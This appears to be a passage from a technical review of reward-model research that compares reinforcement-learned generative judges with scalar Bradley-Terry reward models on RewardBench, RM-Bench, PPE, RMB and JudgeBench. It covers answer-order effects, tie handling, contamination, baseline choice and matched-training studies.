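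Liu and colleagues count the two halves of PPE as separate benchmarks, which gives PPE half of the total weight in their average. Counting PPE once, as Whitehouse and colleagues do in their five-benchmark averages, would widen the judge's lead from 1.2 points to 3.4. Counting the halves separately therefore favors the scalar model, while including RMB favors the judge. On these numbers, DeepSeek-GRM is the better choice for safety training and the BTRM is better for correct answers, but the average doesn't show this difference. RM-R1's average likewise doesn't show that its lead over the best scalar model depends on RM-Bench.

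### Answer order

Swapping the order of the two answers can change a pairwise judge's verdict, but not an ordinary scalar model's. Whitehouse and colleagues ran J1 on PPE Correctness in both orders. J1-8B chose the better answer 59.2% of the time in one order and 58.4% in the other, but it was right in both orders on only 39.1% of pairs. On about another 39%, it was right in only one order. J1-70B was steadier, with 72.9% correct in one order and 61.2% correct in both.

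The single-order score gives the judge credit for verdicts it would have reversed if the answers had been swapped. The both-orders score is too strict. It counts a pair as an error whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order, while a scalar model that can barely separate two answers still gets about half of such pairs right by chance. The average over the two orders is the closest match to a scalar score, because it gives half credit when the judge's verdict changes. That average is 58.8% for J1-8B and 72.6% for J1-70B.

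On PPE, which has 12,700 Correctness pairs in random order, the single-order score is within half a point of the average over both orders, so reporting it favors neither side by much. A single-order score can mislead badly on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B scores 67.4% there in one order, close to J1-70B's 68.9%, and 42.3% in the other. EvalPlanner-8B scores 38.2% in the first order and 62.8% in the second. Gaps this large arise when a judge leans toward one position and the better answer is in that position more than half the time. Whitehouse and colleagues avoid the problem on JudgeBench by requiring a judge to be correct in both orders, a rule that would favor any scalar model in the same column.

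The equivalent problem for pointwise J1 is ties, which Whitehouse and colleagues count as errors. Liu and colleagues shuffle tied answers and take whichever comes first, which amounts to half credit. Giving J1 half credit for ties changes the results.

| PPE Correctness, % | Right in both orders | Changed verdicts or ties | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-8B, pairwise | 39.1 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
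| J1-8B, pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 |
| J1-70B, pairwise | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.6 |
| J1-70B, pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |

In the pairwise rows, the last column averages the two single-order scores. It differs slightly from what the first two columns imply, perhaps because some outputs contained no readable verdict.

At 8B, the pointwise judge scores almost 15 points higher than the pairwise one under the strict rule but no higher with half credit, so it is more consistent, with little or no gain in accuracy. The treatment of ties also affects the comparison with scalar models. When every tie counts as a miss, the 70B pointwise judge scores 65.0%, just below DeepSeek-BTRM's 66.7%. With half credit for ties, it scores about 71.9% and beats the BTRM by 5 points with one judgment per answer, though it is also a much larger model.

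### Choosing a model on the test

Whitehouse and colleagues chose between versions of J1 by their accuracy on RewardBench, one of the five benchmarks on which they report results. This favors J1 on RewardBench, because the highest-scoring version is likely to have benefited from luck. With about 3,000 pairs and accuracy near 85%, luck moves a score by roughly 0.7 points. If a team picks the best of ten equally good versions, the winner will look about 1 point better than it is. The true bias is probably smaller, since versions from the same training run make many of the same mistakes. It could explain part of J1-8B's 3.1-point lead over the matched scalar model on RewardBench, unless the team chose the scalar model the same way, which would inflate both scores. J1's results on the other four benchmarks are more reliable because those benchmarks played no part in the choice.

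DeepSeek-GRM has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths for the penalty that keeps the judge close to its starting model. They kept the strongest, reporting that weak penalties made the judge collapse on parts of the benchmarks, including RMB's harmlessness section. The judge's lead over the BTRM depends on that section, so they seem to have tuned the judge with those results in view. They say they trained the BTRM with the same data and settings where applicable, but they don't mention a separate search for the BTRM's best settings.

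### Contaminated baselines

Chen, Li and colleagues suspect that RewardBench items leaked into the Skywork models' training data, which would inflate the scalar baselines and make RM-R1 look worse than it is. Comparing the original models with the later Skywork releases, which were trained on cleaned data, gives a rough check. The later models score about half a point higher on RewardBench at both 8B and 27B, so leaked items had added little to the original scores unless other changes made up for a loss. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM also trained on pairs from the cleaned collection, so any leaked items that remained after the cleaning could have raised the judges' scores too.

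PPE's test data could also leak into training. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that they can collect new human votes at any time, which would protect the Preference half. The Correctness half uses questions from public tests, which may have been in any base model's pretraining data. That could raise the scores of both judges and scalar models, and newer base models are more likely to have been trained on the questions.

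## How much of the lead survives against the strongest public scalar models?

Very little of the lead survives. In July 2025, two to three months after the four papers first appeared, the Skywork team published *Skywork-Reward-V2* and released eight scalar reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models start from Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 or Qwen3, and the team trained them with the Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs. The baselines below are V2-Qwen3-8B, which starts from Qwen3-8B, and V2-Llama-8B, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scores higher on all seven benchmarks that the team used. JudgeLRM never claimed a lead over scalar models, so the recomputation covers only the other three judges.

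### RM-R1

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scalar model V2-Qwen3-8B beside RM-R1. On RM-Bench, RM-R1's best 32B judge scores 83.9, which is 1.3 points ahead of V2-Qwen3-8B at 82.6. Its lead is 13.0 points over the 70B INF-ORM, the strongest scalar model in RM-R1's own table, which scores 70.9. The 32B Instruct version of RM-R1 is 8.2 points ahead of INF-ORM but 3.5 behind V2-Qwen3-8B. The RMB scores in the table below, and all the scores for V2-Llama-8B, come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

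| Accuracy, % | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B (scalar) | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| V2-Llama-8B (scalar) | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 91.9 |
| RM-R1 32B, DeepSeek-distilled | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, Instruct | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The best RM-R1 model's average lead of 2.7 points becomes a deficit of 4.3 points against V2-Qwen3-8B and about 10 against V2-Llama-8B. Most of the deficit against V2-Qwen3-8B comes from RMB. Averaged over the other two benchmarks, RM-R1 trails V2-Qwen3-8B by less than a point.

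The remaining 1.3-point lead on RM-Bench is too small to rank the two models, because reported scores for the same model differ by more than that. INF-ORM scores 70.9 in RM-R1's table, 73.8 in the one by Wu and colleagues and 75.4 in Skywork's main table, a range of 4.5 points. With Skywork's figure, RM-R1's original lead over INF-ORM would have been 8.5 points instead of 13.0.

The best argument for RM-R1 was its resistance to polished wrong answers, and this advantage holds against one V2 scalar model but not another. On RM-Bench's hard items, RM-R1 scores 76.7, above V2-Qwen3-8B at 70.1 but below V2-Llama-8B at 86.5. A scalar model can therefore also learn not to favor style over correctness.

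The remaining lead also comes with much slower inference. Jiao and colleagues timed several models on two H100 GPUs, providing measurements missing from RM-R1's appendix on overhead. A 7B scalar model took 0.015 seconds per comparison, while the 32B Instruct version of RM-R1 took 10.3 seconds, nearly 700 times as long. An 8B scalar model should be about as fast as the 7B one.

The Skywork team also trained a scalar model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model of the 7B RM-R1, but used different training pairs. It scores 91.7 on RewardBench, 79.6 on RM-Bench and 78.3 on RMB, which is 6.5, 9.4 and 11.9 points above the 7B RM-R1. Its average of 83.2 is also higher than that of RM-R1's best 32B judge.

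### J1 and DeepSeek-GRM

The scores for DeepSeek-GRM and J1 below use one judgment per input.

| Accuracy, % | DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | J1, 70B | V2-Qwen3-0.6B | V2-Qwen3-8B | V2-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 93.3 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| PPE Preference | 64.7 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.8 | 72.9 | 68.3 | 75.1 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 69.0 | | 74.5 | 81.2 | 86.4 |
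| RM-Bench | | 82.7 | 74.4 | 82.6 | 92.8 |

J1-70B and V2-Qwen3-8B are level on RewardBench and RM-Bench. On PPE, J1-70B beats the 27B DeepSeek-BTRM by 2.1 points on average but trails V2-Qwen3-8B by 3.2. Voting over 32 judgments narrows that gap only to 2.5 points. The newer 32B J1 does better, scoring 76.8 on PPE Correctness. That is 1.7 points above V2-Qwen3-8B, with four times the parameters, but still 6.6 points below V2-Llama-8B.

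DeepSeek-GRM loses more of its lead. With 32 votes, it scores 71.0 on Liu and colleagues' average of RewardBench, RMB and PPE's two halves, or 72.8 when an extra reward model screens the judgments before the vote. The smallest Skywork model, V2-Qwen3-0.6B, averages 73.3 with a forty-fifth of the judge's parameters and a single pass per answer. V2-Qwen3-8B averages about 80.

J1-70B and the two V2 models have no JudgeBench scores under a shared protocol. J1-70B's published 60.0% is position-consistent accuracy, which counts only pairs judged correctly in both orders, while the 73.4% for V2-Qwen3-8B and the 80.0% for V2-Llama-8B are ordinary accuracy. J1-70B's average accuracy over the two orders must be between 60%, if it was wrong both times on every other pair, and 80%, if it was right once on each. Its score of 68.9% in one order raises the lower limit to 64.4%.

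The scalar scores need a small correction too, because the Skywork team weights JudgeBench's four sections equally. Weighting every pair equally instead would lower V2-Qwen3-8B to about 71.7 and V2-Llama-8B to about 78.6. V2-Qwen3-8B would then be in the middle of J1-70B's possible range, so the two can't be ranked from the published numbers. V2-Llama-8B is almost certainly ahead of J1-70B, which could match it only by getting nearly every pair right in at least one order.

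Wu and colleagues list J1's strict JudgeBench score of 60.0 beside ordinary scores without a note, which favors their own judge. They count each of their 700 JudgeBench judgments separately, two for each of the 350 pairs, so their 13-point lead over J1-70B compares scores computed under different rules. They also give DeepSeek-GRM a JudgeBench score of 69.0, which is probably its RMB score in the wrong column, since the two numbers are identical.

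### What the newer scalar models cannot prove

The mismatch now favors the scalar models. Skywork's training set has 26 million pairs, about 360 times as many as RM-R1's and about 1,200 times as many as J1's. V2-Qwen3-8B also has a newer base model than RM-R1 or the Llama versions of J1. A win over these judges shows that the scalar model is better, but it gives little evidence about whether the Bradley-Terry loss is a better training method.

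The newer base explains less than one might expect, since V2-Llama-8B starts from an older model than RM-R1 does and beats V2-Qwen3-8B everywhere. The training pairs probably explain much more, because the scalar model that Whitehouse and colleagues trained as a matched baseline for J1-8B has the same base, size and type of loss as V2-Llama-8B.

| Accuracy, % | Scalar model, J1's pairs | J1-8B, same pairs | V2-Llama-8B, Skywork's pairs |
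|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 82.6 | 85.7 | 96.4 |
| PPE | 57.5 | 59.8 | 80.4 |
| RM-Bench | 74.0 | 73.4 | 92.8 |

Changing both the pairs and the training settings moved the scalar model's score by 14 to 23 points, while switching to J1's method moved the score by at most 3.

Data quantity alone doesn't explain the strongest scalar models' scores. The Skywork team trained a scalar model on each of 39 public preference collections and another on all of them combined. None scored above 73.5 on RM-Bench, and the combined one got 70.2. RM-R1's 14B and 32B judges all scored higher, so a developer with ordinary public pairs might still prefer a judge, although those judges are also larger than 8B.

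However, far fewer than 26 million good pairs are enough. An early version of V2-Llama-8B beat INF-ORM's average after training on about 290,000 of Skywork's pairs, close to the 237,000 items used in DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning.

The difference in data is also partly a result of the method. RM-R1 generates seven written judgments per pair, so 26 million pairs would require 182 million judgments, or about 91 billion tokens at only 500 tokens each. Scalar training can use that many labels with much less compute, which is a real advantage. Training a judge on a well-chosen 290,000 of Skywork's pairs would be practical and would allow a much better comparison than any of those above.

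Another doubt is whether benchmark data leaked into Skywork's training data. The Skywork team drew its pairs from more than 40 public sources and removed those that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, but this filter can't catch prompts shorter than 13 words. The team then searched both prompts and answers for shared runs as short as five words, and a language model that reviewed the matches found no real contamination.

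V2-Llama-8B's 77.3 on PPE Preference still looks high for a test made of individual users' votes, where the best rival score in these papers is 68.3. Familiarity with Chatbot Arena's users may explain part of it, since the best score on this test from any of the 39 public collections (69.4) came from a set of Arena votes. This familiarity isn't leakage, but it would not help the model predict other people's preferences.

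### Which baselines did later judge papers use?

The new Skywork models came out in July 2025. The current edition of RM-R1's paper cites work from later that month, yet its table of scalar models still stops at INF-ORM. In October 2025, Jiao and colleagues reused the same nine scalar baselines for Branch-and-Rethink, a two-step judge that first picks a few criteria on which the answers may differ, then rereads the answers with those in mind. They claimed the best results on three benchmarks combined.

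By June 2026 the baseline lists had improved. Wu and colleagues included V2-Qwen3-8B but left out V2-Llama-8B. *Skill-RM* (2026), which presents a judge that follows packaged evaluation instructions, included both. The table below compares each paper's best average with that of the strongest scalar model in its own table, and then with that of V2-Llama-8B on the same benchmarks.

| Judge | Benchmarks averaged | Judge's average | Strongest scalar model listed | Lead | V2-Llama-8B | Lead over it |
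|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues, 14B | RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB | 84.2 | INF-ORM, 78.8 | +5.4 | 91.9 | −7.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 84.3 | V2-Qwen3-8B, 83.2 | +1.1 | 89.7 | −5.4 |
| *Skill-RM*, 27B | RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 86.2 | V2-Llama-8B, 85.6 | +0.6 | 85.6 | +0.6 |

The first two claims to the best average hold only if V2-Llama-8B is left out. The omission matters less for comparing the methods, because both teams trained an 8B judge from Qwen3-8B, which is also the base of V2-Qwen3-8B.

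| Accuracy, % | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 73.4 |
| Jiao and colleagues, 8B | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | 92.0 | 87.9 | | 73.0 |

Both judges beat the scalar model on RM-Bench, by 2.4 and 5.3 points, but lose to it on RewardBench. Wu and colleagues used only 20,000 training pairs, taken from RM-R1's set, while the scalar model used 26 million. The RM-Bench result is the best evidence for reinforcement-learned judges in these tables, because the benchmark tests subtle errors and the judges won with the same base and size as the scalar model and a tiny fraction of the labels. The case is weaker on RMB, where the judge by Jiao and colleagues trails by 9.4 points.

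Some papers make claims that don't hold against the newer scalar models. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes its 32B judge, which scores 91.5 on RewardBench, as top-performing. INF-ORM had already reached 95.1 in 2024, so the judge can be top-performing only among a narrower group of models. The paper also reports first place, with 69.6, on the best-of-N half of RMB's harmlessness test, where Skywork's 1.7B scalar model scores 72.2.

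A strong baseline can also lose because of how the test is designed. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the e-commerce company Shopee, compares the company's 8B generative judge with an 8B scalar model based on Skywork's second series. It reports 83.8% for the judge and 64.3% for the scalar model. The test was Shopee's own, and one of its five categories covers pairs of about equal quality. The judge can answer "tie", while a scalar model needs an added threshold to do so. Part of the 19.5-point gap may come from that category, and outsiders can't check the rest of the gap.

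### The standing in mid-2026

*Skill-RM* (June 2026) has the most recent table comparing both kinds of model, and a generative judge is narrowly ahead. Skill-RM on the 27B version of Qwen3.5 beats the scalar model V2-Llama-8B by 0.9 points on RewardBench 2 and by 2.1 points, or about seven pairs, on JudgeBench, but trails it by 1.3 points on RM-Bench. The judge has more than three times as many parameters, and its base model is about a year and a half newer. Skill-RM on a 122B version of Qwen3.5 averages 84.1, which is behind V2-Llama-8B. These results concern generative judges in general and can't be credited to reinforcement learning.

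The lead also depends on which Skywork model counts as the baseline. The eighth in the series, an experimental release, starts from the same Llama model and adds training pairs that the team first discarded and then relabelled. It averages 88.6 on the same three benchmarks, 2.4 points above Skill-RM's best, but the table omits it.

RM-R1's best 32B judge averages 70.4 in that table, below INF-ORM's 74.0. Its JudgeBench score of 56.1 is probably position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair only if the judge is right in both answer orders. Another judge with the same mark beside its score gets 44.4, which would be worse than guessing under ordinary accuracy. Even if RM-R1 were right in one order on every remaining pair, its ordinary JudgeBench accuracy would be 78.1 and its average 77.7, still just below V2-Qwen3-8B's average of 78.1.

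The later tables' scores for the second Skywork series all match Skywork's own almost to the decimal, so the other teams seem to have copied them. RewardBench 2's public leaderboard lists both kinds of model, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* shows only the top 12 entries as of mid-2025, and none of the four papers' judges is among them. LMUnit, a generative model on a 72B base that checks answers against written tests, led the leaderboard then with 82.1, while V2-Llama-8B scores 84.1.

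General-purpose reasoning models still beat the scalar models where a judge can work out the answer itself. On JudgeBench's coding section, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting gets every pair right, and V2-Llama-8B gets 78.6%. On the logic section, o3-mini gets 89.8% and V2-Llama-8B gets 75.5%. On the knowledge section, V2-Llama-8B leads with 76.6% to o3-mini's 67.5%.

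## What happens when later studies train both kinds on the same model and data?

In later studies by several teams, the reasoning judge usually wins by about 4 to 7 points on RM-Bench, with most of that lead coming from mathematics. No study has yet matched the two kinds of judge on everything that matters. DeepSeek and Meta had mixed results against the scalar models they retrained as baselines. J1-8B beat its scalar counterpart by 2.6 points on average, while DeepSeek-GRM beat its own by 1.2 points at most.

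### A few thousand pairs

*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a scalar model and a reasoning judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The pairs came from about 10,000 human comparisons that NVIDIA released with *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote ten judgments for each pair, and the team dropped pairs for which none matched the human verdict, leaving about 6,000. The scalar model learned the labels of these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The judge first learned to imitate QwQ-32B's longest correct judgment for each pair, then trained with GRPO.

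| Accuracy, % | Scalar model | Judge after imitation | Judge after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 validation pairs | 75.6 | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| HelpSteer3 pairs | 71.9 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| RewardBench | 78.1 | 85.1 | 86.0 |
| RM-Bench | 65.7 | 71.8 | 71.2 |

The last two rows average each benchmark's four sections equally, as most papers do. Hong and colleagues report higher RM-Bench averages (68.3 for the scalar model and 75.1 for the final judge), probably because they weight the sections by size. With equal weights, the judge's lead is 5.5 points instead of 6.8.

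On RewardBench and RM-Bench, the judge had nearly all of its lead before any reinforcement learning, so most of that lead came from QwQ-32B's reasoning. Reinforcement learning helped on the HelpSteer2 pairs, the test closest to the training data, where it turned a small deficit into a 6-point lead. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of about 350 pairs, so that lead is about 21 pairs.

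The length of the reasoning also mattered. The final judge wrote about 1,800 tokens per pair. The team trained another judge to write explanations of about 100 tokens in the style of the human annotators, and it scored 65.1 on RM-Bench, slightly below the scalar model. Writing text before the verdict is therefore not enough to beat a scalar model.

The comparison is still uneven in two ways. The judge learned from a 32B teacher, while the scalar model got only labels. The filter also kept only pairs that a reasoning model could judge correctly, which probably removed some bad labels but also some good ones that are hard to reach by reasoning. A scalar model could have trained on all 10,000 pairs. Hong and colleagues attribute the scalar model's weak results to the small data set. In a second run, on 4,000 pairs with graded verdicts from "much better" to "slightly better", the judge had a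 smaller lead of 6.0 points on RewardBench and 4.0 on RM-Bench.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

With about seven times as many training examples, a scalar model beat the judge on data similar to its training data. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds from Qwen3-4B-Instruct as controls for LatentRM, a hybrid of the two. The 43,201 training examples, each with two to eight ranked answers, come from five public collections covering general chat, mathematics, science and code, safety, and adversarial questions. The team first discarded the 40% of examples that small networks could predict best from surface features of the text, because such examples may teach shortcuts.

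The scalar control scores each answer separately and trains with the Plackett-Luce loss, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The probability of a ranking is the chance that the best answer beats all the others, times the chance that the second-best beats the rest, and so on. If three answers, listed from best to worst, score 2, 1 and 0, the correct ranking has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The generative control reads all the answers together, writes criteria and evaluations, and ends with a score for each answer.

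Reinforcement learning rewards the generative control with Kendall's τ, the share of answer pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Random ranking gives 0 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. With two answers and no ties, an average τ of 0.6 means 80% accuracy.

| | Scalar model | Judge before training | Judge after training | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the five collections, τ | 0.673 | 0.497 | 0.588 | 0.712 |
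| RM-Bench, % | 75.7 | 77.8 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| PPE Correctness, % | 65.8 | 67.2 | 64.0 | 72.1 |

The scalar model beat the trained judge on held-out examples from all five collections, but scored 5.6 points lower on RM-Bench. Lee and colleagues conclude that scalar models overfit, learning superficial patterns that don't carry over to new data. The mathematics results support this conclusion. On held-out problems from the training collection, the scalar model leads by 0.606 to 0.541, but on RM-Bench's mathematics section it scores 71.1% and the judge scores 90.9%. The scalar model may have learned the surface features of wrong solutions in one collection instead of learning to recognize errors.

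On PPE Correctness, which is also new data, the scalar model beats the trained judge by 1.8 points. The judge wins by 9.5 points on the MATH part but loses by 9.5 on short Python programs and by 11.8 on instructions that code can check. Training lowered the judge's average on this benchmark from 67.2 to 64.0. Both kinds of model transfer badly to some new data, and the scalar model's failures are easier to see because they are in mathematics.

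LatentRM adds reasoning to a scalar model. One copy of the language model writes an evaluation of the answers, and a second copy, with a scalar head, reads the evaluation and the answers and outputs the scores. The first copy's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the second copy gives to the correct ranking. If this probability is 0.8 after one evaluation and 0.4 after another, the rewards are −0.22 and −0.92. Their average is −0.57, so training makes the first evaluation more likely and the second less likely by equal amounts.

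A simpler hybrid, which rewards the model that writes the reasoning for its own ranking and trains the scalar head separately, scores 81.7 on RM-Bench and 71.9 on PPE Correctness. LatentRM's reward adds only 1.1 and 0.2 points to those scores, in a single training run. Most of the gain comes from giving the scalar head the reasoning as input. The simple hybrid beats the trained judge by almost 8 points on PPE Correctness, so numerical output doesn't explain the weaker results of scalar models. But a hybrid generates as much text as a judge, so it is slower than a scalar model.

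Lee and colleagues also list scores for released models, including J1 and RM-R1, and warn that differences in data and base models make those scores "not directly comparable". They then write that LatentRM matches or beats much larger models. The list understates J1's scores on PPE Correctness, which favors that conclusion. It gives 52.8 at 8B and 70.2 at 70B, but Whitehouse and colleagues report 59.2 and 72.9. The 52.8 is EvalPlanner's score. With the correct figure, J1-70B is 0.8 points ahead of LatentRM instead of 1.9 behind.

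The tests differ too. Lee and colleagues merged PPE's five pairs per question into one list, so their judge and LatentRM can receive up to ten answers at once. A model given that many solutions can detect which final answer keeps recurring, information J1 doesn't get.

The controls are better matched, though the judge still sees all the answers while the scalar model sees one. All results come from one run with one random seed.

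### The same model with and without reasoning

Wu and colleagues trained one model to judge in two ways, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as base models. The "fast" mode reads both answers and gives its verdict, A or B, as the first token, so it is an answer-only supervised judge and not a scalar reward model. The "slow" mode reasons first, and they trained it with reinforcement learning on top of the fast mode. The 20,000 training pairs include 14,621 on chat, 3,027 on code and 2,352 on mathematics.

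| Accuracy, % | 4B fast | 4B slow | 4B combined | 8B fast | 8B slow | 8B combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.9 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| RM-Bench | 77.7 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
| JudgeBench | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| Average | 76.9 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 |

The combined version starts with the fast verdict and switches to reasoning only if A and B have close probabilities and the model also puts noticeable probability on other tokens. At 8B, it matches the slow mode with 22.5% fewer tokens. The saving matters because a fast verdict takes 0.12 seconds and a slow one takes 27 seconds.

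Reasoning also makes some correct verdicts wrong. On JudgeBench, the 8B slow mode fixed the fast mode's mistake in 25.7% of judgments and turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in 18.1%. On RM-Bench the shares were 12.0% and 4.2%. With a perfect rule for choosing between the two modes, the model would reach 90.3% on JudgeBench, well above its score when it reasons on every pair.

The slow mode's lead includes the benefit of the earlier supervised stage. Wu and colleagues also trained slow judges with reinforcement learning alone. At 8B, this version averages 80.6 across the three benchmarks, 3.1 points above a judge trained only with the supervised stage. At 4B, it averages 76.6, which is 0.3 points below the supervised-only judge, mainly because it often failed to reach a verdict on JudgeBench. The rest of the slow mode's lead needed both stages.

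Wu and colleagues' averages, like those in *Think-RM*, don't weight benchmark sections equally. With equal weights, their combined 8B model scores 85.5 on RM-Bench instead of 87.9. If the Skywork team weighted its RM-Bench sections equally, as it did for JudgeBench, the combined model's lead over the scalar V2-Qwen3-8B shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.9. On JudgeBench, equal weights move the combined model from 0.4 points behind the scalar model to 2.6 ahead, so its average lead across all three benchmarks stays at about 1 point.

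### The same pairs but different base models

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA paper, collected 40,476 human comparisons, some from specialists in science and programming. Its scalar models were trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Training judges from the same base with a method like DeepSeek-GRM's didn't work, so the researchers switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a related model that already reasons before it answers. The paper doesn't report a scalar model on the 49B base, so it compares judges and scalar models trained on the same pairs from different base models.

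| Training pairs | RM-Bench: scalar | RM-Bench: judge | Lead | JudgeBench: scalar | JudgeBench: judge | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 | 82.7 | +4.2 | 68.9 | 75.1 | +6.2 |
| English parts | 79.9 | 82.8 | +2.9 | 73.7 | 73.4 | −0.3 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 84.2 | +1.8 | 69.4 | 72.3 | +2.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3 | 81.7 | +4.4 | 68.6 | 72.0 | +3.4 |

The judge scores between 91.2 and 92.7 on RM-Bench's mathematics section whichever pairs it trains on, while the scalar model ranges from 74.1 to 84.5. The judge's mathematical ability probably came from the 49B reasoning model. The failure at 70B shows that results depend heavily on the training recipe, since Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 successfully from the same Llama model.

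A much smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained both kinds from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same pairs and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They report that the judge was significantly better, but they give the scores only in a chart. Their data included explanations by human annotators, which only the judge could use. They also report that the lead largely disappeared when they used each model to train an assistant, with the probability of the judge's verdict as its reward.

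### The margins side by side

The table gives the judge's lead in points when it makes one judgment per input. The RewardBench and RM-Bench figures for *Think-RM* and for Wu and colleagues weight the sections equally so that the rows are comparable.

| Study | Base model | Training examples | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE | JudgeBench | Still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (DeepSeek-GRM) | Gemma 2, 27B | 237,000 | +4.3 or −1.1 | | −5.3 | | Distillation, number of answers seen |
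| Whitehouse and colleagues (J1) | Llama 3.1, 8B | 22,000 | +3.1 | −0.6 | +2.3 | +7.4 | Number of answers seen |
| Hong and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | 6,000 | +7.9 | +5.5 | | | Distillation, number of answers seen |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | 43,201 | | +5.6 | −1.8 (Correctness) | | Number of answers seen |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | 20,000 | +3.7 | +5.1 | | +2.4 | Baseline isn't a scalar model |
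| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | 20,000 | +4.0 | +6.8 | | +7.3 | Baseline isn't a scalar model |
| Wang, Zeng and colleagues | 70B scalar, 49B judge | up to 40,476 | | +4.2 | | +6.2 | Base model |

DeepSeek-GRM has two possible RewardBench figures, depending on whether the totals or the section scores in its table were swapped. It also leads by 11.1 points on RMB, which none of the other studies used.

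The judge beats its baseline in most cells, and its only clear losses are on PPE. But only the first four rows have a true scalar baseline on the same base model, and two of those four judges used distillation. Of the judges that share their baseline's base model and used no distillation, only J1 wins on most of its benchmarks.

### Mathematics, code and everything else

RM-Bench's sections show where the lead comes from. The NVIDIA row uses the models trained on all of HelpSteer3.

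| Judge's lead on RM-Bench, points | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 8B | +12.8 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +3.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, 4B | +19.8 | +1.4 | +3.1 | −1.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, 4B | +14.1 | +4.1 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | +13.7 | +10.9 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 49B | +8.7 | +8.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

Mathematics is the only section where every judge beats the scalar model by a wide margin. A judge that writes can redo the calculation and check each answer against it, while a scalar model has to recognise a wrong solution in a single pass. Much of this ability exists before anyone trains the judge. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-4B already scored 85.0 on this section, 13.9 points above the trained scalar model, and reinforcement learning added another 5.9 points.

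The judges' lead on code is less consistent. It is small for the weaker models and large for the 8B Qwen and the 49B Nemotron, perhaps because following a program's execution in writing takes a stronger model than solving a school-level equation does. In Hong and colleagues' run on 4,000 graded pairs, the scalar model won on code by 4.5 points. On chat and safety, which matter most for an assistant's ordinary conversations, the judges usually lead by a small margin and sometimes trail. With the multilingual pairs, NVIDIA's scalar model beat its judge on chat by 9 points.

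How unfamiliar the test data is doesn't by itself predict which kind of model does better. Hong and colleagues' judge led by 6.0 points on the most familiar test and by 1.4 on the moderately unfamiliar HelpSteer3 pairs, but its lead widened again on RewardBench and RM-Bench. On HelpSteer3 it led only on code (80.3 against 72.9), tied on general questions and was slightly behind on multilingual and science questions. Since Lee and colleagues found the opposite on familiar data, the number of training examples may matter more than how close the test is to the training data.

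### Model size and data size

Only Wu and colleagues varied model size with the recipe fixed, and they found that the average lead of reasoning grew from 4.6 points at 4B to 6.6 at 8B. The lead grew on code and JudgeBench but not on mathematics. On JudgeBench, the fast 8B model scored 1.9 points lower than the fast 4B one. A larger model trained on the same pairs should not get worse, so part of the growth reflects a weak baseline. Two sizes from one family are also too few to establish a trend.

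Across the studies, model size doesn't predict the judges' lead over scalar models. The 27B DeepSeek-GRM has one of the smallest average leads, and the 4B and 8B judges have some of the largest. The number of training examples predicts the lead somewhat better. The largest RewardBench lead came with 6,000 pairs, and the least convincing overall result came with 237,000. If data size is the reason, training on 22,000 pairs may also have given J1 an advantage over its scalar counterpart. But the studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test this, and none varied the amount of data while holding everything else fixed.

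### Would better-tuned scalar models close the gap?

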